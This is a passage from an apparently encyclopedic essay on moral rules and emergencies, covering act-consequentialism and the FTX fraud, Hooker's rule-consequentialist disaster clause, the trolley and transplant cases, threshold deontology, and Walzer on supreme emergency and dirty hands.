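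Some defenders of publicity argue that morality is public by definition. The philosopher Kurt Baier, for example, called esoteric morality "a contradiction in terms". Eggleston replies, drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that even if this is true, people can still ask whether to follow morality or consequentialist principles. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the surgeon should kill her patient.

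Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, criticizes what de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about blame. In their book, they say that if a justified secret violation comes to light through bad luck, the public should sometimes react with hostility, because otherwise people will think the rule no longer holds. On this view, people ought sometimes to blame someone for doing the right thing. Hooker thinks this conflicts badly with what people mean by blame, which is a response to wrongdoing and not just a way to produce good results. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also doubt that blaming people for following the best decision procedure, which consists mainly of public rules, could do any good. Hooker argues that if those rules determine whom people should blame, they should also determine which acts are wrong.

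De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to keep a link between wrongness and blame by saying that people should reproach themselves when they have done wrong. Hooker replies with the case of a man who is paralysed on his deathbed, unable to communicate, and realises that he has done much less good than he could have. Self-reproach would only make his last days more miserable, so consistent act-consequentialists must say that he shouldn't blame himself, however badly he has acted.

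The two sides also disagree about what "wrong" means. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use it for whatever a person has decisive reason not to do. Hooker objects that someone choosing a sorbet has decisive reason not to pick her least favourite flavour, though picking it would not be morally wrong. He is right that not every foolish choice is immoral, but the example doesn't show that the surgeon lacks decisive reason to kill. She could accept Hooker's account of "wrong" and still think she ought to save four people. His argument from blame is therefore strongest against someone who agrees that the killing would be wrong if the public rules forbade it.

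De Lazari-Radek and Singer also object that public rules may suit some people badly. They imagine a world of one genius and a million people who can follow only the simplest rules, and ask why the genius should be limited to those rules. Hooker admits that shared rules are less attractive in such a world, but replies that he is looking for a morality for people of broadly similar intelligence. The surgeon is one of these people, and her unusual chance to act without being seen does not make her better than others at judging when to kill.

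Most people are more confident that the secret killing is wrong than they are of any theory about consequences, so they have good reason to reject act-consequentialism as an account of what is right, even if they admire its treatment of the hiker. Others can consistently accept the killing, but the surgeon they approve of depends on her patients believing that surgeons would never do this.

### Naive consequentialism and the FTX fraud

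Act-consequentialists often reply that cases like the surgeon's count only against a "naive" consequentialist. The term covers two mistakes. One is to count immediate and visible effects while ignoring fear, imitation and lost trust. The other is to calculate at every decision, even when following rules or habits would have better results. A consequentialist can avoid both mistakes and still judge each act by its total consequences.

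The collapse of FTX set off a public argument about this view. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, took billions of dollars of customers' money without their knowledge, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Because of his ties to the effective altruism movement, press coverage often suggested that utilitarian ideas were partly to blame. It is unclear to what extent he took the money for charity.

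Consequentialists in the movement replied that, even by their own standards, stealing to give could be expected to do more harm than good. A thief who is caught loses the money and the chance to do good later, and he discredits other people who work for the same causes. He may also have been wrong about the benefits. This reply is strong because a fraud against depositors is much more likely to be discovered than the secret transplant. The fraud has to stay hidden until all the money is back, and a rush of withdrawals can expose it at any time, as happened at FTX.

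The fraud was also not an emergency. No particular group of people was about to die unless FTX took its customers' deposits, and Bankman-Fried could have given away his own money. The driver and the hiker have no lawful alternative. So the FTX case is not evidence that people should never break a rule to prevent an imminent death.

Critics of consequentialism can accept this account of the fraud and still object to the reason it gives. They think taking the customers' money was wrong because it belonged to the customers, whatever the odds of getting caught. They can ask about a similar fraud with almost no risk of discovery, in which the thief would repay every customer and save many lives with the profits. An act-consequentialist may say that no real fraud is like that, but he would have to approve of one that was. Replying that the critic has only attacked a naive version of the view is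 fair when somebody has overlooked a consequence, but it doesn't answer the objection when the case already counts every consequence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer deserve credit for facing that case directly.

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* offers consequentialists another reply. It argues that examples like Thomson's surgeon assume either that consequentialists care only about immediate effects or that they accept causal decision theory, on which people should consider only what their own act will cause. Under some rival theories, they should also consider what others could predict about anyone who reasons as they do. If patients can tell how surgeons think, a surgeon who is willing to kill in secret may have no patients, even if nobody ever discovers a killing. But this doesn't help in the situation Sidgwick's argument was about, where patients wrongly assume that their surgeon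 thinks like everyone else.

Calling reasoning "naive" can also stop useful thinking. People can be biased towards keeping rules as well as breaking them. A hiker who is proud of never having broken the law might stay out in the blizzard too long because he can't bear to smash a stranger's window. Yet some people treat any argument for breaking a rule as a sign of bias, much as Yudkowsky recommended treating arguments for seizing power.

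Consequentialists sometimes add that people can misuse any moral theory, so Bankman-Fried's crimes are no argument against theirs. His crimes don't show that the theory is false, but act-consequentialists judge teaching by its results, as they judge everything else. If teaching their theory led enough people to talk themselves into fraud, they would have to stop teaching it, even if they still believed it was true.

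## The rule-consequentialist view of a public code with an exception for disasters

Sidgwick thought some exceptions to moral rules should stay secret. John Stuart Mill, writing a little earlier, thought people should know about exceptions in advance, because a known exception damages trust less.

### Mill on lying

In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that social well-being depends mainly on people being able to trust what others say. Every departure from the truth, even an unintentional one, weakens that trust a little, so someone who lies for convenience acts like one of mankind's worst enemies. But Mill said that all moralists accept some exceptions. The main one is when denying a fact is the only way to save someone from a great and undeserved evil. His examples were keeping information from a criminal and keeping bad news from someone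 who is dangerously ill.

Mill worried that people would stretch the exception beyond the cases that need it, and that it would make them rely less on what others say. To limit both effects, he wrote that the exception "ought to be recognized, and, if possible, its limits defined".

He didn't explain how this would work, but an example can show it. Suppose a householder lies to a man with a knife about where his intended victim is hiding. If the neighbours have always understood that people may lie to would-be murderers, they learn nothing new about the householder from this lie, and they will go on believing him about everything else. If they had thought he never lied, they might start to wonder what other exceptions he makes.

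Mill's example of the sick person is less convincing. If everyone knows that doctors hide bad news from dying patients, no patient can take comfort from good news. Would-be murderers also can no longer trust what people tell them, but nobody has a reason to protect that trust. So it matters what happens once everyone knows about an exception, and rule-consequentialists base their test of right and wrong on this.

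Mill admitted that people deceive themselves when tempted to make an exception, but replied that this happens under every moral code, because no one can write rules of conduct that never need exceptions. Scholars disagree about whether Mill was a rule-consequentialist. He wanted people to follow established rules in ordinary life but to appeal directly to general happiness when two rules conflict, which is closer to the case-by-case view.

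### Hooker's formulation

Brad Hooker developed the best-known modern version of the theory in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition in full in its review of the book. An act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it, and the ideal code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off, and subtracts the burden of getting people to internalise the code. Each part of this definition affects what the code allows in an emergency.

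People *internalise* a rule when it shapes what they want and how they are disposed to act, which Hooker contrasts with memorising a rule without caring about it. Someone who has internalised a rule against theft is reluctant to steal, feels guilty if he does and blames others who do. Early rule-consequentialists counted only the results of people obeying a rule, but rules also have effects that don't depend on anyone obeying them on a particular occasion. A cabin owner sleeps better if she knows that most people are reluctant to break in, even if nobody ever walks past. Philosophers call this benefit *assurance*, meaning people's justified confidence that others will keep a rule.

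Teaching people to care about a rule takes time and effort from both the teachers and the children who learn it. This is the rule's *internalisation cost*, and it rises when the rule is complicated or goes against people's natural inclinations. The American philosopher Richard Brandt did much to bring these costs into the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandt's *Ethical Theory* (1959) assessed rules by the results of compliance, but from 1963 onwards he argued that the costs of teaching and learning a code also count. His later work also gave a large role to assurance.

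Hooker specifies an *overwhelming majority*, which he puts at about 90 per cent, because a code designed for a world of perfect people would leave out rules that real people need. If everyone always obeyed the rules against theft and assault, teaching rules about punishment would take effort and bring no benefit, so the ideal code would omit them. The exact percentage is somewhat arbitrary, but it has to be high enough to keep the idea that everyone should accept morality, and low enough to leave a realistic number of people who don't. An exception for emergencies must therefore take into account the thief who falsely claims to have been caught in a blizzard.

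Hooker defines the code for *each new generation* to keep old prejudices out of the calculation. If he counted the cost of changing the minds of adults who believe that women should obey men, a sexist code would have an advantage because people had already accepted it. So he imagines teaching the code to children who have no moral beliefs yet but naturally favour themselves and a few people close to them. Critics ask who would teach these children. If the teachers have already internalised the ideal code, somebody must have taught them. If they haven't, there will be costs when the new code conflicts with what they believe.

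The phrase *everyone everywhere* means that one code applies to all. An act-consequentialist can recommend different ways to make decisions to different people, depending on their abilities and circumstances. But Hooker tests a code by what happens when people in general internalise it, so a surgeon can't claim a private rule that would work well only for her.

Hooker uses *expected* value because nobody can know which code would be best. It would also be unfair to blame people for following rules whose bad results nobody could have foreseen. If wrongness and blame go together, as Mill thought, then wrongness should depend on what the evidence supports. Calculations of expected value will often be rough. If two codes seem equally good, Hooker chooses the one closer to conventional morality, since large social changes tend to have unexpected consequences, which are usually bad.

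Some rule-consequentialists, including Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller, prefer to rank codes by the results of teaching them to everyone. They include the results of some pupils learning the rules badly or not at all, so they don't have to choose an acceptance rate such as 90 per cent. Their version also fits well with the publicity condition, because a code that everyone is taught is bound to be public knowledge. Choosing between the two versions makes little difference to the emergencies discussed here, since both count what people will do with an exception once they have learned it.

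### Comparing three rules

The Stanford entry illustrates internalisation costs with two imaginary codes. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and has a value of n once people accept it. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and has a value of n + 5. The internalisation costs are 1 for code A and 7 for code B, which leaves n − 1 for code A and n − 2 for code B. Code A is therefore better overall, even though code B would do more good if there were no internalisation costs.

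The same method can compare three versions of a rule, such as the one against breaking into other people's property. The first version has no exceptions and uses code A's figures. The second allows a break-in whenever it would do more good than harm, and uses code B's figures. The third allows a break-in only to prevent a disaster. The remaining numbers in the table, including a separate figure for the harm of lost assurance, are invented to show how the comparison works.

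| Rule | Value once accepted, before lost assurance | Internalisation cost | Lost assurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never break in | n | 1 | 0 | n − 1 |
| Break in whenever it does more good | n + 5 | 7 | 4 | n − 6 |
| Break in only to prevent a disaster | n + 4 | 2 | 1 | n + 1 |

The third rule gets most of the benefit of the second because preventing a few disasters matters more than many small gains. Hooker makes a similar point by comparing two ways of making decisions, each of which leads to 1,000 acts. The first produces 990 of the best possible acts and 10 disastrous ones, while the second produces 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best. The second way may well be better overall, although it never selects the best act. A good code must therefore take account of disasters, even if it gives up many small improvements.

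The rule "break in whenever it does more good" is short but hard to teach. Children would have to learn to treat a stranger's loss as seriously as their own, and to give up any benefit that would help somebody else slightly more. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker doubts that people could become so impartial without caring less about everyone, including their families. As evidence of bias, he notes that voters tend to think the party that would do the most for them personally would also benefit the whole country.

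If everybody tried to do the most good and knew how biased people's judgements about this are, they would have less assurance about how others would behave. A cabin owner would have to expect a break-in from anyone who could persuade himself that he needed her things more than she did. Hooker thinks people would then spend much of their time and money protecting themselves, and would be reluctant to rely on promises or cooperate on anything that takes time. "Trust would break down," he writes in a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes. Adding a long list of special exceptions to the rule would have a similar effect, because each exception would give a tempted person another excuse.

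An exception for disasters weakens assurance much less, because disasters are rare and other people can often recognise one. The owner knows that the code allows a stranger to break into her cabin during a deadly blizzard, but not for a free holiday. The exception also gives her some assurance, since she may one day be caught in a storm herself and need someone else's cabin.

With these figures, the disaster rule beats the rule without exceptions as long as it reduces assurance by less than 3 units. If it reduces assurance by more than that, Berkeley would be right to refuse exceptions, at least for this rule. If teaching children to weigh everyone's good took only 2 units, the second rule would still rank behind the third, at n − 1, unless its loss of assurance also fell below 2. So to show that the disaster rule is best, rule-consequentialists need evidence about how people learn rules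 and how they react when others break them.

### The disaster clause

Critics have long accused rule-consequentialists of worshipping rules, because they seem committed to following the ideal code even when this would obviously be disastrous. Brandt answered that the ideal code would itself require people to prevent disasters, even if they had to break other rules to do it. Hooker gives the same answer. In his version, the rule to prevent disasters overrides the other rules, so a person may lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding.

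The clause is a requirement as well as a permission. Hooker thinks it can require sacrifices that are significant when added up over a person's lifetime, but no greater. It would therefore be wrong for the driver to let his passenger die because he was afraid of a fine.

Hooker distinguishes preventing disasters from doing as much good as possible. If breaking a promise would do only slightly more good than keeping it, the disaster clause doesn't apply, because nothing terrible will happen if you keep your word. It applies only when far more is at stake. Hooker uses this distinction to answer critics who say that the clause turns his theory back into act-consequentialism.

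How bad the threatened harm must be depends on which rule a person would have to break to prevent it. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, quotes Hooker's view that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but that stealing requires a larger one and seriously injuring innocent people a much larger one. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, explains why a single standard for every rule would not work. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, but if one death always counted, a person would be allowed to cut off somebody's legs to save someone else's life.

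Woollard treats "disaster" as a technical term. An outcome is a disaster relative to a particular prohibition, in a particular context, if the ideal code would permit people to break that prohibition to avoid it. To decide whether five deaths count as a disaster, we therefore have to ask what would happen if people in general learned that they may break the prohibition to prevent five deaths. It isn't enough that five deaths are a disaster in the ordinary sense. Philosophers dispute whether the exception for disasters is too vague to guide anyone.

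Woodard also thinks that you still have a reason to follow the ordinary rule when the disaster clause overrides it. He describes a series of cases in which you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday but can prevent harm to another person only by breaking the promise. In the first case the harm is tiny and you should keep the promise, while in the last it is a disaster and you should break it. Woodard thinks that you have both a reason to keep the promise and a reason to prevent the harm in every case, and only their relative weight changes. On his account, the disaster clause marks the cases in which the ordinary reason to prevent harm outweighs the reason to follow the rule, rather than adding a new reason.

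This helps explain why the hiker should feel bad about the window. He has internalised the rule against damaging people's property, and his reluctance to do such damage doesn't disappear in a storm. It makes him look for an unlocked door first, burn the old chairs before the good table and leave his address. A code that taught people to stop caring about property in emergencies would give owners much less assurance.

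### A rule about obeying the law

Rule-consequentialists can use the same method to decide when a person may break the law. Where the laws are reasonably just, the ideal code will require people to obey them, because laws let strangers rely on one another. A driver crosses a junction on a green light without slowing because she expects the cross traffic to stop. If drivers stopped at red lights only when it seemed worthwhile, she would have to slow at every junction, and more people would die in collisions.

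A rule of always obeying would protect this reliance but would leave some people to die for the sake of a traffic light. A rule of obeying unless disobedience does more good would allow any confident driver to ignore a light when he was late for an important meeting. The best rule is therefore probably something like this: *obey the law unless breaking it is the only way to prevent a disaster, break it no more than necessary, and repair afterwards whatever damage you can.*

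The first condition follows Mill, who allowed a lie only when nothing else would prevent the evil. If an ambulance can arrive in time, the exception doesn't apply to the driver. What counts as a disaster depends on what the law protects, so it takes less to justify parking in a forbidden place than to justify running a red light. Breaking the law no more than necessary keeps the exception from spreading and lets other people predict what a person in an emergency will do. Repairing the damage reduces the harm to people who didn't cause the emergency, so they have less reason to resent or fear the exception.

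This is a moral rule, and the criminal law need not contain the same exception.

### The driver and the hiker

The driver can save his passenger's life only by breaking the traffic laws. Her death would clearly be a disaster relative to those laws. But he also has to follow the rule against endangering others, which limits how he may drive. If he slows down at the red light and checks that the junction is clear, he might add a chance of one in several thousand that somebody will be killed. If he races through a crowd of schoolchildren, he may cause a worse disaster than the one he is trying to prevent.

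Other drivers lose little assurance from a public exception of this kind. They already watch for ambulances, and very few of the cars they meet will have a dying passenger. The code might treat Mr Pipe differently, because the boy he drove to hospital was in terrible pain but was not going to die. Severe pain could perhaps justify going somewhat over the limit on an empty road, but it would not justify running a red light.

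The hiker's case is easier, because his life is at stake and he can pay for nearly everything he damages. Almost everyone, including the owners of mountain cabins, has reason to want a code that lets people save their lives in this way. Once the exception is public, owners can also prepare for it. An owner might leave firewood and a spare key where a stranded walker would find them, so that the walker wouldn't have to break a window.

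### The bystander at the switch

How the code applies to the bystander is less clear, because he would be killing someone. Hooker thinks only preventing a very large disaster can justify seriously injuring an innocent person, but he gives no exact number, so preventing five deaths may or may not be enough.

There is a good argument for allowing the bystander to turn the trolley. Suppose that six workmen are assigned to the two tracks at random each morning. Before the assignment, each man has a five in six chance of being on the main track and a one in six chance of being alone on the side track. If a trolley runs away that day, a rule that lets bystanders throw the switch cuts his risk of death from five in six to one in six, so he has good reason to want people to accept the rule. It would not frighten him away from work, and few people will ever have a chance to misuse it.

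However, a general permission for private people to kill to save a greater number would be very dangerous, because it would sometimes encourage people who have misjudged the danger. A narrow exception for turning an existing threat away from a larger group would avoid most of that risk, and it would probably be easy to teach because many people already find it natural. But each narrow exception makes the code longer, and this one may hardly be worth teaching because such situations are so rare. The code probably permits the bystander to throw the switch, but a rule-consequentialist should be much less confident about this than about the hiker.

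### The surgeon, even in secret

The argument about the workmen seems to support the surgeon as well. A person who doesn't know whether he will be one of the five patients or the healthy young man has a better chance of surviving if surgeons may kill one to save five. The cases differ because people can respond to a rule about surgeons by staying away from hospitals.

Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons would use such a rule 100 times a year. They would kill 100 people and save 500, for a net gain of 400 lives. Suppose also that 10 million people need hospital treatment each year, and that one in 10,000 of them would die because fear of surgeons kept them at home. That would add 1,000 deaths, so the rule would cause 600 more deaths than it prevented. Surgeons would also have to overcome their reluctance to kill their patients, which probably would not make them better doctors. The ideal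 code therefore forbids the killing, and the five deaths do not count as a disaster relative to this prohibition.

On the case-by-case view, secrecy made the surgeon's killing permissible by removing any chance that someone would discover it. But a rule-consequentialist judges a rule that nearly everyone has learned. If that rule let surgeons kill whenever they were certain of secrecy, it would frighten patients even if no one ever discovered a case. So a surgeon who is certain of secrecy acts just as wrongly as one who is likely to be caught.

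Hooker can admit that the secret killing would save four lives on balance and still call it wrong. Act-consequentialists find this incoherent in a theory that cares about consequences. Hooker replies that he defends the theory because it fits people's firmest moral convictions better than its rivals and explains them impartially, and that his case doesn't begin from a duty to do the most good. Brandt argued instead that people would choose such a code if they knew all the relevant facts, had normal concerns for themselves and others, and had roughly equal bargaining power.

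The verdict on the surgeon depends on facts about human beings. If patients would keep visiting hospitals whatever surgeons were allowed to do, a rule permitting the transplant might save lives overall, and the ideal code might include it. Rule-consequentialists can answer that no real population is like that, and that a code should suit people as they are. But the young man on the operating table might object that this is the wrong reason for sparing him, since what the surgeon would do to him seems wrong however other patients would react.

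## The rights-based view of the trolley and the transplant

On the rights-based view, killing the young man in the clinic is wrong because his body belongs to him and he refused to give it up. He can make this complaint against the surgeon without mentioning any other patient. The surgeon would have wronged him just as much if nobody ever found out and no patient stayed away from a hospital.

Philosophers who hold this view are *non-consequentialists*, or deontologists. They deny that it is always right to do whatever has the best results, though they can still care about results. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes their prohibition on harming people as a *side constraint*, which takes priority over the greater good rather than merely weighing against it. On one version, side constraints are rights that each person holds against everyone else. Thomson borrowed the legal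 philosopher Ronald Dworkin's metaphor that rights "trump" utilities. She took this to mean that doing the most good is not enough to justify infringing a right.

This view can easily explain why the hiker may break a window and burn some firewood, because some rights are more stringent than others. Thomson was reluctant to say that the bystander may cross the lone workman's land, or use his nail file, to throw the switch. But she accepted other people's judgement that he may, because the property rights involved are minor. The rights the hiker infringes are also minor compared with a life.

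The bystander is harder to explain, because most people approve of his action even though he kills a man who has not agreed to die, as the surgeon would. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, cites research by John Mikhail in which 90 per cent of a diverse group thought diverting the trolley was permissible and 92 per cent thought performing the transplant was wrong.

### Harming and failing to help

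Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. The driver can only stay on a track with five men on it or steer onto a track with one. The judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he finds a culprit for a crime. He does not know who committed it, so he would have to frame an innocent man and have him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Most people think the driver should steer onto the other track but are appalled at the idea of framing someone.

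Catholic moralists explained the difference with the *doctrine of double effect*. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but does not intend, although it would be wrong to intend the same harm, even as a means to something good. If the man on the track finds a foothold and survives, the driver does not jump down and "brain him with a crowbar", but the judge needs his victim dead and will have to kill him another way if the hanging fails.

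Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but another case helped to change her mind. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Making the gas seems wrong, even though his death would be only a side effect and of no use to anyone.

So Foot turned to the difference between *negative duties*, such as not killing or robbing people, and *positive duties* to help them. She thought negative duties were generally stricter. A parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children. The tram driver has a negative duty to the five men and another to the one. He cannot keep both, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge, the surgeon and the hospital with the gas would each injure one person to help others.

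This distinction also offers some protection against blackmail. Suppose a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless you torture one. If only the numbers counted, anyone could make it your duty to do something terrible by threatening to do something worse. Foot thought you may refuse, because the duty not to torture is stricter than the duty to stop other people from torturing. She did not claim that this holds no matter how many lives are at stake.

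### Thomson changes her mind

A bystander who does nothing lets the five die but kills nobody, so Foot's account seems to require him to leave the switch alone. In 1985 Thomson felt that he may throw it, and she concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die was too blunt to settle such cases. She looked instead at how each person would carry out the rescue.

Thomson tested the obvious idea that the two cases differ because the surgeon uses the young man. The surgeon needs the young man in order to save anyone, whereas the bystander could still save the five if the lone workman vanished. In Thomson's variation, the side track loops back towards the five, and a trolley sent along it would kill them if the lone workman were not fat enough to stop it. The bystander now needs the workman to be there. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, because she could not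 believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

Thomson's own explanation was that the bystander diverts an existing threat from five people to one, by means that infringe no serious right of that person. If he turned the trolley and it somehow missed the workman, he would have done the workman no wrong. Thomson called this permission a "distributive exemption". The surgeon cannot claim it, because he does not transfer his patients' organ failure to the young man. Someone who shoves a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body cannot claim it either, because shoving a person off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

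In one of Thomson's examples, a side track has been out of use for ten years, and the mayor has set out picnic tables on it for convalescents from the city hospital, guaranteeing that no trolley will ever come that way. One convalescent is having lunch there when a trolley runs away, and the mayor is by the switch. Thomson thought it clear that the mayor may not turn the trolley, though to her surprise some people disagreed. An act-consequentialist would ask how far the breach would weaken public confidence in official promises. Thomson holds that the convalescent has a right against the mayor because he relied on the mayor's word, and that he would have this right even if nobody else knew about the promise.

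Thomson admitted that she was unsure why morality should contain a distributive exemption. She also thought there was some reason to say that the ordinary bystander wrongs the workman, even though he is permitted to turn the trolley, because the rescue kills the workman.

In a later article, *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. As Kamm explains her reasoning, suppose the bystander can save the five by turning the trolley right, where it will kill a workman, or left, where it will kill the bystander himself. Thomson argued that he may not sacrifice the workman to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead. Morality does not require him to give up his own life either, so he may let the five die. And if he would not sacrifice himself when he could, he cannot decently sacrifice someone else in the ordinary case, where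 sacrificing himself is not an option. Thomson went back to Foot's view that the driver may turn the trolley, because he would otherwise kill five people, but the bystander may not.

Kamm replies that people may sometimes impose harms that they would not accept themselves. Kamm thinks you may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else, even if you would not have done so if the trolley were going to bounce towards you. In *Character and the Trolley*, Shaver points out that people who approve of the bystander already know that the workman does not consent, but still think it worse for the five to die.

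Kamm also thinks Foot's account permits too much. Suppose the driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge in front of it. The driver would kill one person instead of five, as he does when he steers, but Kamm thinks pressing the button is as wrong as the transplant. In her view, both the driver and the bystander may turn the trolley, but the workman need not accept this and may send it back if he can.

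These replies seriously weaken Thomson's later argument, but they do not provide the explanation she was looking for in 1985. Non-consequentialists agree that the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, but they still disagree about whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

### Eleven steps from the trolley to the transplant

Nye argues that they can't find the explanation because there is no moral difference between the two cases. He starts with the trolley and changes one detail at a time until he arrives at the transplant. First the bystander kills a child called Bugsy with a different trolley from the one that threatens the five, then by moving a different piece of track, then with a trolley that had been standing still. Next, a pilot must bomb a missile that is about to kill five children, and his bombs will also kill Bugsy. Later, the pilot can stop the missile only by convincing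 its crew that he has killed a child they care about, and eventually they have to see Bugsy's body. Then somebody has to destroy Bugsy's organs to disable the missile, and finally a surgeon transplants them. Nye thinks that none of these eleven changes matters any more than the colour of a victim's skin.

Nye gives further arguments besides appealing to the reader's agreement at each step. Suppose it were worse to kill someone with a stationary trolley than with a moving one. A person might then be able to save the five either by diverting a moving trolley into two children or by starting a stationary one that would kill only Bugsy. He would have to kill the two children, and Nye argues that he could not justify this to their parents. Nye also checks for small differences that might add up. He asks whether any of the changes could justify an extra one-in-eleven risk of killing a child, or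 taking seven years from a child who would otherwise live another 77, and answers no each time.

The distinction between harming and failing to help does better on this kind of test. In one case, seven children are about to suffer organ failure, and a surgeon with the right drugs can reach either a group of five or a group of two in time. He could treat the five and let the two die, or treat the two and then kill Bugsy, another child, whose organs would save the five. Killing Bugsy would leave one child dead instead of two, but Nye finds it plausible that the surgeon should treat the five and leave Bugsy alone.

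If the trolley and the transplant are morally equivalent, then either the surgeon may kill or the bystander may not turn the trolley. Nye would say the bystander may not turn it. He thinks benefiting some people at the expense of others is harder to justify than helping some people rather than others, and that saving five lives is not enough to justify killing anyone. Following the philosopher Peter Unger, he suggests that people approve of the bystander because they group all six workmen together as people in danger from the trolley. They might judge differently if the bystander could divert the trolley only by ramming it with another one, sending both down a hill to crush a man napping in a hammock in his yard.

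A critic might say that when a person is going to kill somebody either way, the number of victims keeps us from noticing any subtler difference. Nye replies that we still notice the difference between harming and failing to help in the case of the seven children, which is a fair answer. He is less convincing about using people. He argues that "you were just using me" is a complaint about deception, and that it would be a bizarre understatement if somebody had killed your friend. But the young man objects to the surgeon treating his body as a supply of parts for other people, not to being tricked. Someone can believe that this makes a killing worse without thinking that killing is otherwise a small matter.

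### How many lives are enough

Some deontologists think the prohibition on killing is absolute. Rawling, in *Deontology*, contrasts them with consequentialists, who may require someone to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to stop others from intentionally killing many more.

A common objection is that absolutists care more about keeping their own hands clean than about the people who will die. *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) treats this worry about "moral purity" as a reason not to base moral prohibitions on values that are special to each agent. Thomson described a surgeon who has poisoned five of his patients to inherit from them and now repents. If they die, he will have murdered five people, but if he kills the young man for his organs to save them, he will have killed only one. Concern for purity would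 therefore lead him to operate, but Thomson thought he plainly must not, because a person may not infringe someone else's right in order to improve his own moral record.

This defence of absolutism is much less persuasive when millions of lives are at stake. Threshold deontologists therefore hold that rights and prohibitions apply whatever the consequences, until the threatened harm passes a very high level. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes a version in which a person may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but may, or even must, do so if it would save enough people.

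It is hard to say how many lives are enough to justify killing someone. Suppose the threshold is 1,000. Then you may kill the young man to save 1,000 people but not 999. He loses his protection when a thousandth person falls into danger, although nobody thinks you could kill him to save that person alone. A rescuer who wanted to save the 999 would also have a reason to lure somebody else into danger.

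Threshold deontologists can answer that no exact number exists, and that people may not deliberately create their own emergencies. Nye, who allows killing only to prevent a "mind-bogglingly" greater harm, thinks any plausible ethics must make vague comparisons like this. It takes much less to justify a smaller wrong, so you may prick someone with a pin to save a life. Nye also applies the threshold to risks. A military strike might be certain to save one innocent person but have a 10 per cent chance of killing another. A long series of such strikes would save about ten people for each one killed, and Nye thinks even that ratio is too low to justify them.

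The disaster clause is vague too, but rule-consequentialists can at least choose between limits by comparing what would happen if everyone learned them. A threshold deontologist cannot choose this way, because he thinks the limit depends on the strength of the victim's right. He may have to rely instead on people's considered judgements about particular cases.

### Supreme emergency and dirty hands

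The American political theorist Michael Walzer defended a threshold for war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that civilians have a right not to be attacked, which armies must normally respect even if they lose the war as a result. He made an exception for a "supreme emergency", in which defeat is close and the enemy threatens something much worse than an ordinary defeat. His main example was the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain had few allies left against Nazi Germany and almost no way to attack it except from the air. The bombers could not hit factories accurately at night, so they aimed at cities.

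Walzer thought the British bombing of German civilians might have been justified while a Nazi victory was a real danger. But the bombing continued long after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and that danger had passed, and most of the German civilians it killed died in those later years. As Nye notes, Walzer's case for the early bombing also depends on the assumption, which Walzer did not endorse, that the bombing made Germany much more likely to lose. Nye cannot see how the British could reasonably have believed this. However terrible a Nazi victory would have been, it could not justify killing civilians in raids that did little to prevent one.

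Walzer's exception is also weak because it depends on a difference between individuals and communities that he was not sure he could explain. He accepted that an individual may not kill innocent people to save his own life, but he thought a political community in an emergency may do so to save itself. If a community matters because of the people in it, it is hard to see how the community could have a right to kill that none of them has.

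Rule-consequentialists do not need to give communities any special status. Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, treats the rules of war as near-absolute constraints whose purpose is to minimise the horror of war. On this approach, the code should include an exception for supreme emergencies only if armies who learned it would cause less suffering overall. That is doubtful, since governments at war readily believe they face one.

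Walzer also thought that a leader could do the right thing and still be guilty, which philosophers call the problem of *dirty hands*. In a 1973 essay he imagined a politician who comes to power promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought that he may be right to give the order but has still committed a moral crime, and that a good man would feel guilty and perhaps accept some penance for it.

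Feinberg's hiker owes the cabin's owner money and perhaps some regret, but nobody thinks he is guilty. Critics say that calling the politician both right and guilty is a contradiction. Walzer's defenders can reply that the prisoner still has a complaint against him, much as Thomson's workman has one against the bystander, and that saving other people does not cancel it. It is still hard to explain why the politician should feel guilt, and not only sorrow for the prisoner, if every alternative was worse.

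A rule-consequentialist can say that someone brought up to hate torture will feel guilty about it even when the disaster clause allows it, and that this is good because a leader who felt no guilt would order torture too readily. But on Walzer's view, the politician feels guilty because he is guilty, whether or not the feeling does any good.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Rule-consequentialists and defenders of rights also disagree about why the secret transplant is wrong. Rule-consequentialists say it is wrong because a code that allowed it would frighten patients away from hospitals and make surgeons less reluctant to kill. The young man could fairly object that this has very little to do with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists judging rules instead of acts among several attempts by consequentialists to mimic the attractive parts of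 deontology. Critics think rule-consequentialism is correct to condemn the surgeon but gives the wrong reason.

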